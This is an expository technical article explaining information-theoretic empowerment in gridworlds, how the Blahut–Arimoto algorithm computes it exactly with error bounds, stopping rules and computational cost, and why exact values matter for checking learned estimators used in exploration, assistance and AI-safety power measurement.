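# Exact empowerment from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as a test of learned estimators

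## What is empowerment, and why do estimates of it need an exact value to be checked against?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what happens to it later. The agent can be anything that senses and acts, such as a robot, a game-playing program, an animal or a person at a keyboard. An agent with three bits of empowerment can, roughly, bring about any one of eight futures that it could tell apart, and an agent whose actions change nothing has zero bits. The idea comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. It treats the world between an action and its consequences like a telephone line, with the action as the input and the later state as the output.

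In a small artificial world with fully known rules, a computer can calculate empowerment exactly. In a robot simulator or on the web it usually cannot, so researchers estimate empowerment with neural networks trained on recorded experience. The accuracy of these estimates is hard to check, and small worlds are one of the few settings where they can be compared with the exact value.

### A room with 25 cells

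The usual small world is a gridworld, a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. One example is an empty room of 5 × 5 cells, where (1,1) is the bottom-left corner and (3,3) is the centre. The state is the cell the agent occupies, so there are 25 states. The agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

A table of transition probabilities, p(s' | s, a), completes the description. Each entry is the probability that the agent ends in state s' if it takes action a in state s. The room needs 25 × 5 × 25 = 3,125 entries, nearly all of them zero. If the floor is dry, every entry is 0 or 1. For example, "up" from (3,3) always leads to (3,4). If the floor is slippery and each attempted move has a one in five chance of leaving the agent in place, "up" from (3,3) leads to (3,4) with probability 0.8 and leaves the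 agent at (3,3) with probability 0.2.

The one-step transition probabilities also determine the probabilities for longer sequences of actions. To find the probability of ending in s' after two actions, multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of the second, then sum over every cell the agent might pass through in between. Repeating this gives the table for any number of steps.

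### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty about something not yet observed. For a random variable X with probabilities p(x) it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The entropy of the agent's position is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, if the agent is equally likely to be in any of the 25 cells, and zero if its position is certain. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

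Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average amount that seeing one variable reveals about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Suppose the agent stands in the corner of the dry room and picks each of its five actions with probability 1/5. Up and right move it, but down, left and stay all leave it in the corner, so an observer who finds it there cannot tell which of the three it chose. The mutual information between the action and the end cell is 1.37 bits, well below the 2.32 bits (log₂ 5) needed to identify the action.

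A channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities p(y | x). In the room, each starting cell has its own channel, with actions as inputs and end cells as outputs. The channel does not say how often each input occurs, and the mutual information depends on that. The channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y).

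In the corner, the agent can do better than choosing its actions with equal probability. If it goes up a third of the time, goes right a third of the time, and takes an action that keeps it in place the remaining third, the three end cells become equally likely. The mutual information rises from 1.37 to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. No other distribution does better, so 1.58 bits is the capacity.

### The definition and its origin

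Empowerment is this capacity, with sequences of actions as the inputs:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S' | s).

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of n actions, where n is the horizon, and S' is the state in which the sequence ends. The source distribution p(a) assigns a probability to every possible sequence. With five actions and a horizon of two, there are 25 sequences. In this open-loop form, the agent commits to a whole sequence at the start and does not revise it. The maximising distribution is used only to score the state. An agent with high empowerment may stay still, because empowerment measures what the agent could do.

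Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in two 2005 papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They proposed it as a utility function, a score for how good a situation is, that would suit any animal or robot without redesign. Strong players of the board game Othello, they noted, seek mobility, the number of moves open to them; a chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates; and a person with money can do more things. They summarized the shared principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in sight. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), cites earlier related ideas, including the cyberneticist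 Heinz von Foerster's maxim about increasing the number of one's choices and the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which concerns situations where actions seem to have random effects or none.

Counting actions would be a simpler way to measure options, but it fails in both directions. Different actions may have the same result, as in the corner, and one action may have several results, as on the slippery floor. Capacity handles both. On the dry floor it does reduce to counting, though of end states. The action sequence fixes the end cell, so H(S' | A) is zero and only H(S') remains to maximise. Entropy is greatest when all reachable cells are equally likely, which makes empowerment the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. For the 5 × 5 room this gives:

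| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner (1,1) | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| Middle of a wall (3,1) | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 19 cells, 4.25 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| Centre (3,3) | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

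The centre scores highest until the horizon is long enough for the agent to get anywhere from anywhere, when all positions score the same. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows a gridworld map with the same peak in the middle, although its agent can react to what it encounters on the way.

On the slippery floor, counting reachable cells gives the wrong answer, because the agent at the centre can still reach five cells in one step but can no longer choose reliably among them. Its one-step empowerment falls from 2.32 to about 1.65 bits. The best source distribution is also no longer obvious. It gives a probability of about 15% to "stay", the one action that never fails, and about 21% to each of the four moves. For general noisy channels, people find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, an iterative procedure from 1972.

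In the original experiments, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put a box on an endless grid and computed five-step empowerment around it. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells from any starting cell, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, and empowerment near it drops to 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and also perceive where it is, empowerment near it rises as high as 7.79 bits, because each end state now includes the box's position. In a 10 × 10 maze, they found that ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was higher in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Much of empowerment's appeal is that the same formula applies in all these cases, with only the transition probabilities changed.

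### Why people want the number for large environments

Exploration was an early reason to estimate empowerment. A reinforcement learning program learns from rewards through trial and error, so it has little to learn from where rewards are rare. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) used empowerment as an internal reward that needs no external one, and estimated it directly from images. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) use an estimate to steer simulated robots toward states worth exploring around. For example, picking up a key opens up a new room. The environments have also grown considerably. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions and observations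 of 1,345 numbers each. They defined empowerment over the agent's inventory, and report that early in training the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

Other researchers want to use empowerment to evaluate AI agents. A benchmark usually needs people to write tasks and decide what counts as success, and it can miss abilities outside those tasks. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) propose instead to measure how much an agent's actions influence later states while it browses the web or uses software tools. They estimate effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between actions and later states under the agent's actual behaviour, without maximising over other ways it could have behaved.

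An assistant that guesses a person's goal can guess wrong, so Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, suggested that it instead increase the person's empowerment, or ability to control the environment. They tested this in a gridworld where a simulated person was surrounded by heavy blocks that the assistant could move. When the person was walled in at the centre, they reached their goal in all 100 trials with the assistant that raised empowerment, and in half with a goal-guessing assistant that treated every cell as a possible goal. When given a correct shortlist of two goals, the goal-guessing assistant also succeeded every time, and it took fewer steps (2.57 on average against 4.8).

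Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, applied the approach to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, using effective empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to fill in predictable text and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. The training relies on how predictable the next stretch of code is to a language model, without ever computing a capacity. The researchers connect this predictability to empowerment under certain assumptions.

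AI safety is another reason to measure empowerment accurately. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) argue in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that we need a quantitative measure of power to notice when an AI system is amassing it or people are gradually losing it. Empowerment is one of two candidates they examine. Anyone using such a measure would care about the actual number, because a slow decline in human control could be smaller than a bad estimator's error.

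### The missing right answer

Nobody knows the true value of empowerment in most of these settings. Garg and colleagues say that computing it is intractable in their continuous environments, so they judge their estimator by whether its map looks right, with high values at the junctions of a maze and low values in the dead ends. It does well by that standard. They also ran four other estimators, adapted to the same recorded data. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, one gave a noisy map with roughly the right trends, one failed, and one produced values with practically no upper limit. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions, since three of the four measured the influence of a single action rather than a longer-lasting skill. Without a reference value, no one can tell how much of the remaining disagreement is error or whether the good-looking map is accurate in bits.

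Checking whether an estimate looks right is also a weak test, because people can often find a plausible explanation for a result afterwards. Garg and colleagues' estimate falls when a simulated robot arm lifts a block. They explain that the gripper has to stay closed to hold the block, which leaves the arm fewer ways to affect its future. That may well be right, but if the estimate had risen, someone could have explained it by pointing out that a lifted block can go to more places.

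In a small world, a fast estimate of empowerment can be checked against a more direct calculation. Du and colleagues needed a fast substitute for empowerment in their study with human users, and chose the spread of end states over random simulated futures. In a gridworld, they compared it with a direct count of the distinct end states in 1,000 sampled trajectories. With the substitute, the simulated person nearly always reached the goal, but took an average of 8.79 steps from a corner, compared with 5.24 using the direct count, and 6.71 compared with 4.8 from the centre. They attribute the extra steps to inaccuracy in the substitute, which occasionally led the assistant to block the goal. The human study, on a simulated moon lander, had no direct value for comparison.

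When the transition probabilities are known, the comparison can be even more precise, because each state's estimate can be checked in bits. Suppose a learned estimator returns 1.37 bits for the corner of the dry room, where the exact value is 1.58. The estimate is 0.21 bits too low, though it looks plausible because it is positive and lower than the value at the centre. An agent that chooses its five actions evenly gets 1.37 bits, so the estimator has probably learned the room's transitions but failed to find the best source distribution. In Crafter, the same mistake would produce an equally plausible number, but there would be no exact value to compare it with.

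## How does the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm compute the exact value?

Guessing the best source distribution worked in the corner of the dry room but not on the slippery floor, and Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2022), in *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions*, note that no general formula for it is known. Arimoto (1972), in *An algorithm for computing the capacity of arbitrary discrete memoryless channels*, and Blahut (1972), in *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*, independently found the same step-by-step method for computing it. Arimoto's procedure needs only arithmetic, logarithms and exponentials. Blahut derived the method by rewriting capacity as a maximum over two variables at once.

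### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm works on one starting state at a time. Its input is a table with a row for each action a and a column for each possible end state s', where each entry is the probability p(s' | a) of reaching that end state after that action. For a horizon of n steps, each row is a sequence of n actions, so the number of rows grows exponentially with n, but the procedure stays the same. From here on, a stands for either a single action or a sequence of actions.

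The algorithm keeps one probability p(a) for each row and starts with all of them equal. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the mixture q(s') = Σ p(a) p(s' | a). This is the distribution of end states that an observer would expect before learning which action the agent took.
2. For each action, compute D(a) = Σ p(s' | a) log₂ [p(s' | a) / q(s')], where the sum runs over end states and zero entries contribute nothing.
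3. Replace each p(a) by p(a) · 2^D(a) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

D(a) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here it measures, in bits, how much the distribution of results from action a differs from the mixture. It is zero when the two are identical. The average of D(a) under the current source is the mutual information, so the algorithm gets that value as a by-product of every round.

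The third step moves probability towards actions with distinctive results. As those actions become more common, the mixture becomes more like their results, so their D falls. The algorithm converges when every action still in use has the same D, and that shared value is the capacity. Many papers use natural logarithms and write exp D(a) instead of 2^D(a), which gives the same update.

The starting distribution has to give every action a nonzero probability. Each update multiplies an action's current probability by a factor, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero, however useful it is.

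### A noisy example by hand

Suppose an agent has two actions. "Stay" always leaves it where it is. "Go" takes it to the next cell half the time and otherwise leaves it in place. With a uniform source, the agent ends up in its original cell with probability 0.75 and in the next cell with probability 0.25. The two divergences are

D(stay) = log₂ (1 / 0.75) = 0.415

D(go) = ½ log₂ (0.5 / 0.75) + ½ log₂ (0.5 / 0.25) = 0.208

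Their average, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information under the uniform source. For the update, 2^0.415 is 1.333 and 2^0.208 is 1.155. Dividing each by their sum gives a new source of 0.536 for "stay" and 0.464 for "go". Further rounds continue in the same direction:

| Updates made | p(stay) | p(go) | Mutual information | Largest D(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.3113 | 0.4150 |
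| 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.3175 | 0.3809 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.3201 | 0.3590 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0.3218 | 0.3310 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.3219 | 0.3228 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.3219 | 0.3219 |

At the limit, the agent is in its original cell with probability 0.8, and both divergences equal log₂ (1 / 0.8), or 0.322 bits. This is the agent's empowerment. It is low, even though the agent has two actions and two possible end states, because "go" is unreliable. The best source favours "stay" for the same reason.

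### Why it cannot get stuck

When the channel is fixed and only the source varies, mutual information has no lower local peaks where an optimisation method could get stuck before reaching the global maximum. This follows from writing it as H(S') − H(S' | A). The second term is an average over actions, so it is linear in the source probabilities. The first term is the entropy of a mixture, and blending two distributions gives an entropy at least as high as the weighted average of their entropies. The difference is therefore concave, or dome-shaped. The dome can have a flat top, where several sources achieve the same maximum, which is the capacity.

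Blahut's double maximum explains why these particular updates climb the dome. Imagine someone who sees the end state and has to guess the action, using a table of guesses r(a | s'). This table is a decoder. Define

F(p, r) = Σ p(a) p(s' | a) log₂ [r(a | s') / p(a)],

where the sum runs over actions and end states. If the source is fixed, the best decoder is the one that follows Bayes' rule, r(a | s') = p(a) p(s' | a) / q(s'), and F then equals the mutual information. If the decoder is fixed instead, the best source is exactly the one in step 3, and F becomes log₂ Z. Each round thus improves the decoder and then the source. Neither change can lower F, so the mutual information never falls from one round to the next. The same two-part structure reappears in learned estimators that use a neural network as the decoder.

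### An upper and a lower bound in every round

Each round of the algorithm also gives an upper bound on the capacity, which limits how far the current value can be below it. This bound is useful because a sequence that never decreases could still stop short of the capacity, or approach it so slowly that nobody could tell how large the remaining gap was.

The lower bound is the mutual information of the current source, which by definition cannot exceed the capacity. For the upper bound, let p* be an optimal source and q* its mixture, both unknown. Average the current divergences D(a) using p* as the weights. A little algebra gives

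Σ p*(a) D(a) = C + KL(q* ‖ q),

where C is the capacity and the last term is the divergence of the optimal mixture from the current one. A divergence is never negative, so the average on the left is at least C. An average also cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. Together these facts give

current mutual information ≤ C ≤ largest D(a).

Both bounds can be computed without knowing p*, and the difference between them is the capacity gap. In the example above, the first round places the capacity between 0.311 and 0.415 bits. At the centre of the slippery room, a uniform source gives bounds of 1.645 and 1.688 bits, and the true value is 1.651 bits.

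Here "exact" means that these bounds put a proven limit on the error, as with a figure of 0.3219 and a gap of 0.001. A program that stops can only approximate the capacity of most noisy channels, because it cannot print the number in full. Boche and colleagues show that the capacity is generally a transcendental number even for a channel with two inputs and two outputs that flips its input with a fixed rational probability.

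The gap between the bounds usually overstates the error. After five updates in the example, the mutual information is within about 0.0001 bits of the capacity, while the upper bound is still 0.009 bits too high. The gap is therefore a cautious estimate of the lower bound's error.

### How many rounds it takes

The same identity limits the number of rounds. According to step 3, the logarithm of p(a) changes by D(a) − log₂ Z in each round. Averaging this change under p* shows that the divergence of the optimal source from the current one shrinks by

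C + KL(q* ‖ q) − log₂ Z,

which is at least C − log₂ Z. Since log₂ Z lies between the mutual information before the round and the mutual information after it, C − log₂ Z is a measure of the remaining error. The source therefore moves closer to the optimum by at least the remaining error in every round. With m inputs and a uniform start, the divergence is at most log₂ m to begin with, so the errors of all the rounds together cannot add up to more than log₂ m. Because the error never grows, after k rounds it is at most

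log₂(m) / k.

Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024) set out this argument, which goes back to Arimoto's paper, in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*. With five actions and a horizon of two there are 25 sequences, and the bound guarantees an error below 0.001 bits after about 4,650 rounds. For the same error, the guaranteed number of rounds grows only in proportion to the horizon n, because the logarithm of 5ⁿ is n times the logarithm of 5. The size of the table is a much bigger obstacle to using longer horizons.

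Most channels need far fewer updates than this. In the "stay" and "go" example, each late update removes about three eighths of the remaining distance to the best source. After ten updates, the bound allows an error of 0.1 bits, but the actual error is about a millionth of a bit. The gap falls below 10⁻⁶ after about 25 updates. Noise makes convergence much slower. If "go" succeeds only one time in 100, each update removes about 0.6% of the distance, and reaching the same gap takes more than a thousand updates.

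Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues (2020) found in *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* that convergence is exponential for many channels, with the error shrinking by a roughly constant factor each round, but slower for others. The slow cases involve an action that is exactly on the borderline of being useful, meaning that its D equals the capacity but the best source gives it no probability.

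This can happen in a small world. Suppose "left" and "right" each work half the time and otherwise leave the agent in place. Used equally, they give 0.5 bits. A third action, "hold", keeps the agent in place with some probability and otherwise lets it slip to either side with equal chance. The best source includes "hold" only if it works more than about 89% of the time. At that threshold, the probability that the algorithm assigns to "hold" falls only in proportion to 1/k, to about 1.6% after 100 rounds and 0.16% after 1,000. The error in the empowerment value is much smaller because it depends on the square of that probability. After 100 rounds, the value is already correct to about 0.0001 bits.

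The general theory of this slow case is incomplete. *On a Proof of the Convergence Speed of a Second-order Recurrence Formula* (2022) proves the 1/k pattern for an approximation of the algorithm under four assumptions, but only a very small fraction of the channels it examined met all four.

Fasoulakis and colleagues instead study how many rounds the algorithm needs to get within a fixed tolerance ε of the capacity. They prove that, for any channel, the error falls exponentially until it reaches ε, and conclude that the number of rounds grows only with log(log(m) / ε) rather than log(m) / ε. This conclusion treats the rate of the exponential as a constant, but their proof guarantees only that each round removes a fraction ε / log(m) of the remaining divergence. With 25 sequences and a tolerance of 0.001 bits, that fraction is about one part in 4,650, and a guarantee based on it would require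 some 39,000 rounds, more than the older bound. The theorem helps explain why the early rounds make fast progress, but it does not give a better estimate of how many rounds to plan for.

They also prove that the algorithm converges exponentially to an exact optimum if the set of optimal sources has positive volume. All optimal sources produce the same mixture, so the set can have positive volume only if every action has the same effect, in which case empowerment is zero.

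In practice, a program can compute the gap in every round and stop when it is small enough, so none of these guarantees has to be tight.

### When nothing is random

On the dry floor, the algorithm finishes after one update. If action sequence a always leads to the cell T(a), its row in the table has a single 1, and D(a) reduces to −log₂ q(T(a)). Multiplying by 2^D(a) then means dividing by q(T(a)), the current probability of ending in that cell.

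The algorithm starts with m equally likely sequences, of which n(s') end in s', so the mixture is q(s') = n(s') / m. The update makes each sequence's probability proportional to 1 / n(T(a)), which gives each of the N reachable cells a total probability of 1/N. Every D(a) then equals log₂ N, so the two bounds meet at the value that counting cells gives. Mohamed and Rezende derive this result in an appendix and note that the resulting source would make a good exploration policy because it visits every reachable end state equally often.

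In the 5 × 5 room with a horizon of two, the 25 sequences that start at the centre reach 13 cells. Five sequences return to the centre ("stay, stay" and the four that go out and back). Two sequences end in each of the eight cells around the centre, and one ends in each of the four cells two steps away in a straight line. The update gives each of the five returning sequences a probability of 1/65 and each of the four straight ones 1/13. From a corner, 11 of the 25 sequences end in that corner.

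Skipping the maximisation therefore lowers a cell's value more where more sequences lead to the same place. Under a uniform source, the centre's value is 3.54 bits instead of 3.70, and the corner's is 2.11 instead of 2.58. The difference between the two cells is then 1.43 bits instead of 1.12.

Published runs fit the one-update result fairly well. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, computed five-step empowerment in a deterministic world of four connected rooms, with up to nine actions per cell. Starting from a uniform source, the algorithm typically needed three or four iterations. One update reaches the answer, and a second is enough to show that it has stopped changing. The extra one or two probably come from rounding or from how the program counts iterations.

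### When to stop

Many iterative programs stop when an iteration changes very little. That rule can fail badly for this algorithm, because a small change may mean either that the source distribution is nearly optimal or that it is converging slowly.

A door has a keypad with five buttons and a code ten presses long. Only one of the 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences is correct, and because the lock is faulty, that sequence opens the door only one time in ten. Every other sequence leaves the door shut. The capacity is 0.055 bits, and to achieve it the source distribution must put more than a third of its probability on the correct code.

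A uniform source gives the code a probability of about one in ten million. The first update makes it 4.5 times more likely, which is still less than one in two million, and the mutual information rises from about 0.0000002 to 0.000001 bits. A program that stops when the source or the mutual information changes by less than 10⁻⁵ would stop here and report almost zero empowerment. The bounds would show the mistake immediately, because D for the correct code is 2.19 bits in the first round. If the program keeps going, the code's probability exceeds one tenth within about 30 updates.

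This failure matters for anyone who uses the exact value as a reference, because a learned estimator is also likely to miss rare sequences with a large effect. If both miss them, the two values will agree even though both are wrong.

Researchers who compute empowerment use quite different stopping rules. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues stop when the source changes by less than 10⁻¹² between rounds. This is strict enough to avoid the keypad problem, and in their deterministic world the answer is exact anyway. But the rule provides no error bound, so it would need more care in a very noisy world.

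Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, use a threshold of 10⁻⁵. Their agent lives on a 5 × 5 grid with two food sources that may or may not contain food, and its end state includes its position, its energy and a noisy observation of the food. They report that the algorithm typically reaches the threshold after 50 rounds, but do not specify which quantity has to change by less than 10⁻⁵. The number of rounds suggests that most runs did not stop at the very start, as the keypad run would, but the threshold alone is a poor guide to the remaining error. If each round removes 1% of the error, for example, a change of 10⁻⁵ leaves an error of about 10⁻³. Printing the largest D(a) would have shown how large the error could be, with little extra computation, since the program computes every D(a) anyway. They solve each state separately,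 so an error in one state cannot spread to others.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues stop iterating when the capacity gap itself falls below 10⁻⁶, or after 50,000 iterations. This is the only one of the three rules that limits the error directly, provided the run ends because of the gap rather than the iteration limit.

Their study also shows how much the result depends on which rows the table includes. Each row is a whole policy, which can react to what the agent encounters, and the outcome is the agent's state after a random number of steps. The random timing makes the channel noisy even though the room is deterministic, so counting cells no longer gives the empowerment. A room with 25 cells and five actions has up to 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) policies that pick one fixed action per cell, far too many to list. Ji and colleagues therefore drew 500 random reward functions for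 each starting cell, found the best policy for each one, and ran the algorithm on the resulting policies. The algorithm's upper bound, and therefore the gap of 10⁻⁶, applies only to those policies. Adding a missing policy could raise the capacity but never lower it, so the result is a lower bound on empowerment as they define it, and they describe it that way.

A small gap also doesn't guarantee that the source is close to an optimal one. Boche and colleagues prove that no program can compute an optimal source for an arbitrary channel to within any chosen error, even though programs can do this for the capacity. Near-ties illustrate the difficulty. If two actions have identical effects, any split of probability between them is equally good, but if one is very slightly less reliable, the best source may drop it entirely. A tiny difference in the table can therefore change the best source a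 lot while hardly changing the capacity. This is also why a learned estimator may have the right number of bits even if its source looks nothing like the algorithm's.

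## How fast does the cost grow with the horizon, the actions and the size of the world?

Each round of the algorithm goes through every table entry a fixed number of times, so the work depends mostly on the size of the table. With |A| actions, a horizon of n and S possible end states, the table has |A|ⁿ rows and |A|ⁿ × S entries. An empowerment landscape needs a separate table for each of the S starting states, so one round for the whole world takes work proportional to |A|ⁿ × S². Mohamed and Rezende write this as O(N^K S²), where N is the number of actions and K is the horizon. A grid of D × D cells has D² states, so the work grows as N^K D⁴. The formula leaves out the number of rounds, which ranges from one or two on a dry floor to thousands in a very noisy world.

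For an agent with five actions in a 20 × 20 room, the table for a single starting cell grows like this:

| Horizon | Action sequences (rows) | Entries, with 400 end states | Memory at 8 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1.25 million | 10 megabytes |
| 8 | 390,625 | 156 million | 1.25 gigabytes |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 3.9 billion | 31 gigabytes |
| 15 | 30.5 billion | 12.2 trillion | 98 terabytes |

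Doubling the length of the room's walls multiplies the computation for the whole landscape by 16. With five actions, adding three steps to the horizon multiplies it by 125. Adding actions has a larger effect at longer horizons. Going from five actions to nine multiplies the number of rows by about 19 at horizon 5 and by about 357 at horizon 10.

Many of the entries are zeros that a program can skip. In five steps the agent can reach at most 61 cells, which leaves about 191,000 nonzero entries out of 1.25 million. In ten steps it can reach up to 219 cells, so skipping zeros saves less than half the work, and it doesn't reduce the number of rows.

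### Boxes and beliefs

Each movable object multiplies the number of states. If a 400-cell room contains one box, a state specifies the positions of the agent and the box, which gives 400 × 399 = 159,600 states. A second, identical box raises the number to about 32 million. Because the formula squares S, adding a single box means the landscape takes about 160,000 times as much computation. Mohamed and Rezende consider an extreme case in which the state is a black-and-white image of D × D pixels. There are 2^(D²) such images, or about 10¹²⁰ for a 20 × 20 image. Mohamed and Rezende computed exact values only for rooms without moving parts, with at most 400 states and a horizon of five. For their worlds with keys, flowing lava and predators, they had only the learned estimates.

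The formula overestimates how much computation a box adds, because most of the 159,600 states are out of reach from any one start. In the box world of Klyubin and colleagues, the highest five-step empowerment is 7.79 bits, which corresponds to 221 distinct end states, compared with 61 without the box. Each table therefore grows only moderately, and most of the extra computation comes from filling 159,600 tables instead of 400. Many of those tables give the same empowerment, because an agent more than n steps from the box cannot touch it within the horizon and so has the same empowerment as in an empty room. In an empty square room, rotations and reflections reduce the 400 starting cells to 55 distinct cases.

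Partial observation adds states even when there are no objects the agent can push. In the 5 × 5 world of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, the agent cannot see from a distance whether the two food sources contain food, so its state includes a belief about each source, which is the probability that it contains food. Rounding each belief to the nearest 0.1, as they do, gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. With 25 positions and 31 energy levels, this makes 93,775 states. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 would make about 7.9 million.

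Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a horizon of five, which gives 3,125 action sequences per state and 293 million across all states. The food sources are in opposite corners, eight steps apart, so an agent at one source cannot reach the other within the horizon. A horizon of ten would be long enough, but they ruled it out because it required too much computation. It would have multiplied the number of sequences by 3,125.

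The two rival measures in their study have a horizon of about 100 steps in the same world. Both use value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the current values of the states it leads to. Work done for one state therefore helps with the others, and 250 to 400 sweeps through the states were enough. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote point out that empowerment has no recursion of this kind, so each state needs its own optimisation.

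The reason is that different first actions can lead to the same futures. At the centre of the dry 5 × 5 room, each of the five actions leads to a cell from which the agent can reach five cells in one more step. These groups of five overlap and cover only 13 different cells, so the centre's two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. If the groups had no cells in common, it would be log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. The overlap cannot be calculated from the one-step values of the neighbouring cells, which are 2.32 bits each. A program can still reuse lists of reachable cells, or tables of outcome probabilities, from one starting state to the next, but it cannot combine the empowerment values themselves.

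### Shortcuts that keep the value exact

Listing every action sequence is often a wasteful way to compute empowerment. In a deterministic world, a breadth-first search avoids most of the work of counting the reachable states. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) observes that with five choices per step, a program still has to evaluate 5ⁿ sequences to count them, but that is true only if it tries each sequence separately. A breadth-first search starts with the agent's current cell and, at each of the n steps, applies every action to the newest cells, ignoring any cell it has already found. It can ignore those because the agent can stay where it is, so a cell it can reach early is still reachable at the end. Since the search handles each cell only once, in the 400-cell room it looks up at most 2,000 transitions per starting cell, whatever the horizon. For ten steps,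 it finds the same number of cells as trying all 9.8 million sequences.

A breadth-first search has to compare complete states, which limits the saving in worlds with many objects. Salge and colleagues computed 15-step empowerment in a world of 3 × 3 × 8 blocks, where the agent can pick up blocks and put them down elsewhere. They counted only the agent's final location, so the value cannot exceed log₂ 72, or 6.17 bits. But two paths to the same location may leave the blocks in different places, which changes what the agent can do next. The search would have to keep both states, and the blocks can be arranged in an enormous number of ways.

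In a noisy world, a program can merge action sequences that have the same distribution of end states. On the slippery floor, each move succeeds or fails independently, so "up, right" and "right, up" are interchangeable in open space. Only the number of times each action occurs matters there, which leaves 126 distinct rows instead of 3,125 at horizon 5, and 1,001 instead of 9.8 million at horizon 10. Near a wall, the order matters and the saving is smaller. The program can merge partial sequences as it builds them, without listing the full set first, because two sequences that give the same distribution over complete states will still do so after the same further actions.

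A row with no duplicate can still be deleted without changing the capacity if it is a weighted average of other rows, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) prove in *Intrinsic Capacity*. Suppose the agent on the slippery floor could also step carefully, which always moves it up. The ordinary "up" would then be equivalent to stepping carefully 80% of the time and staying put 20%, so deleting "up" would not change the capacity. The proof uses the divergence D(a) from the algorithm. The averaged row's D is at most the same weighted average of the other rows' Ds, so it cannot exceed the capacity if theirs do not.

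Rounding errors may make rows that should be identical differ slightly. Yang and colleagues quote a continuity bound that limits how much merging such rows can change the capacity. In a table of 3,125 rows and 400 end states, if no row changes by more than one part in a million (measured as half the sum of the absolute changes), the capacity changes by less than 0.00013 bits. The merged table therefore still gives an exact value in the sense used here, with a slightly larger error bound.

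An optimal source also never needs more sequences than there are end states. Among the sources that produce the optimal distribution of end states, the mutual information is linear in the sequence probabilities, which must satisfy one linear constraint per end state. A linear problem of this kind always has a best solution with no more nonzero probabilities than constraints. At horizon 10 in the 400-cell room, the agent can therefore achieve its full empowerment with at most 219 of the 9.8 million sequences.

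The theorem does not identify those 219 sequences. A program could start with a small set, compute its capacity, and look for an omitted sequence whose D is higher than that capacity. If it finds one, it adds that sequence to the set and repeats the computation. If it can prove that none remain, the value is exact for the full table. The difficulty is searching the omitted sequences without listing them all.

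### How hard the problem is without enumeration

No method can do that search quickly in every noisy world unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt this. The evidence for this limit comes from research on planning. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) considers an agent that, as in open-loop empowerment, must commit to a sequence of actions without observing anything on the way, and seeks the sequence with the highest expected reward. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best expected reward in every such world.

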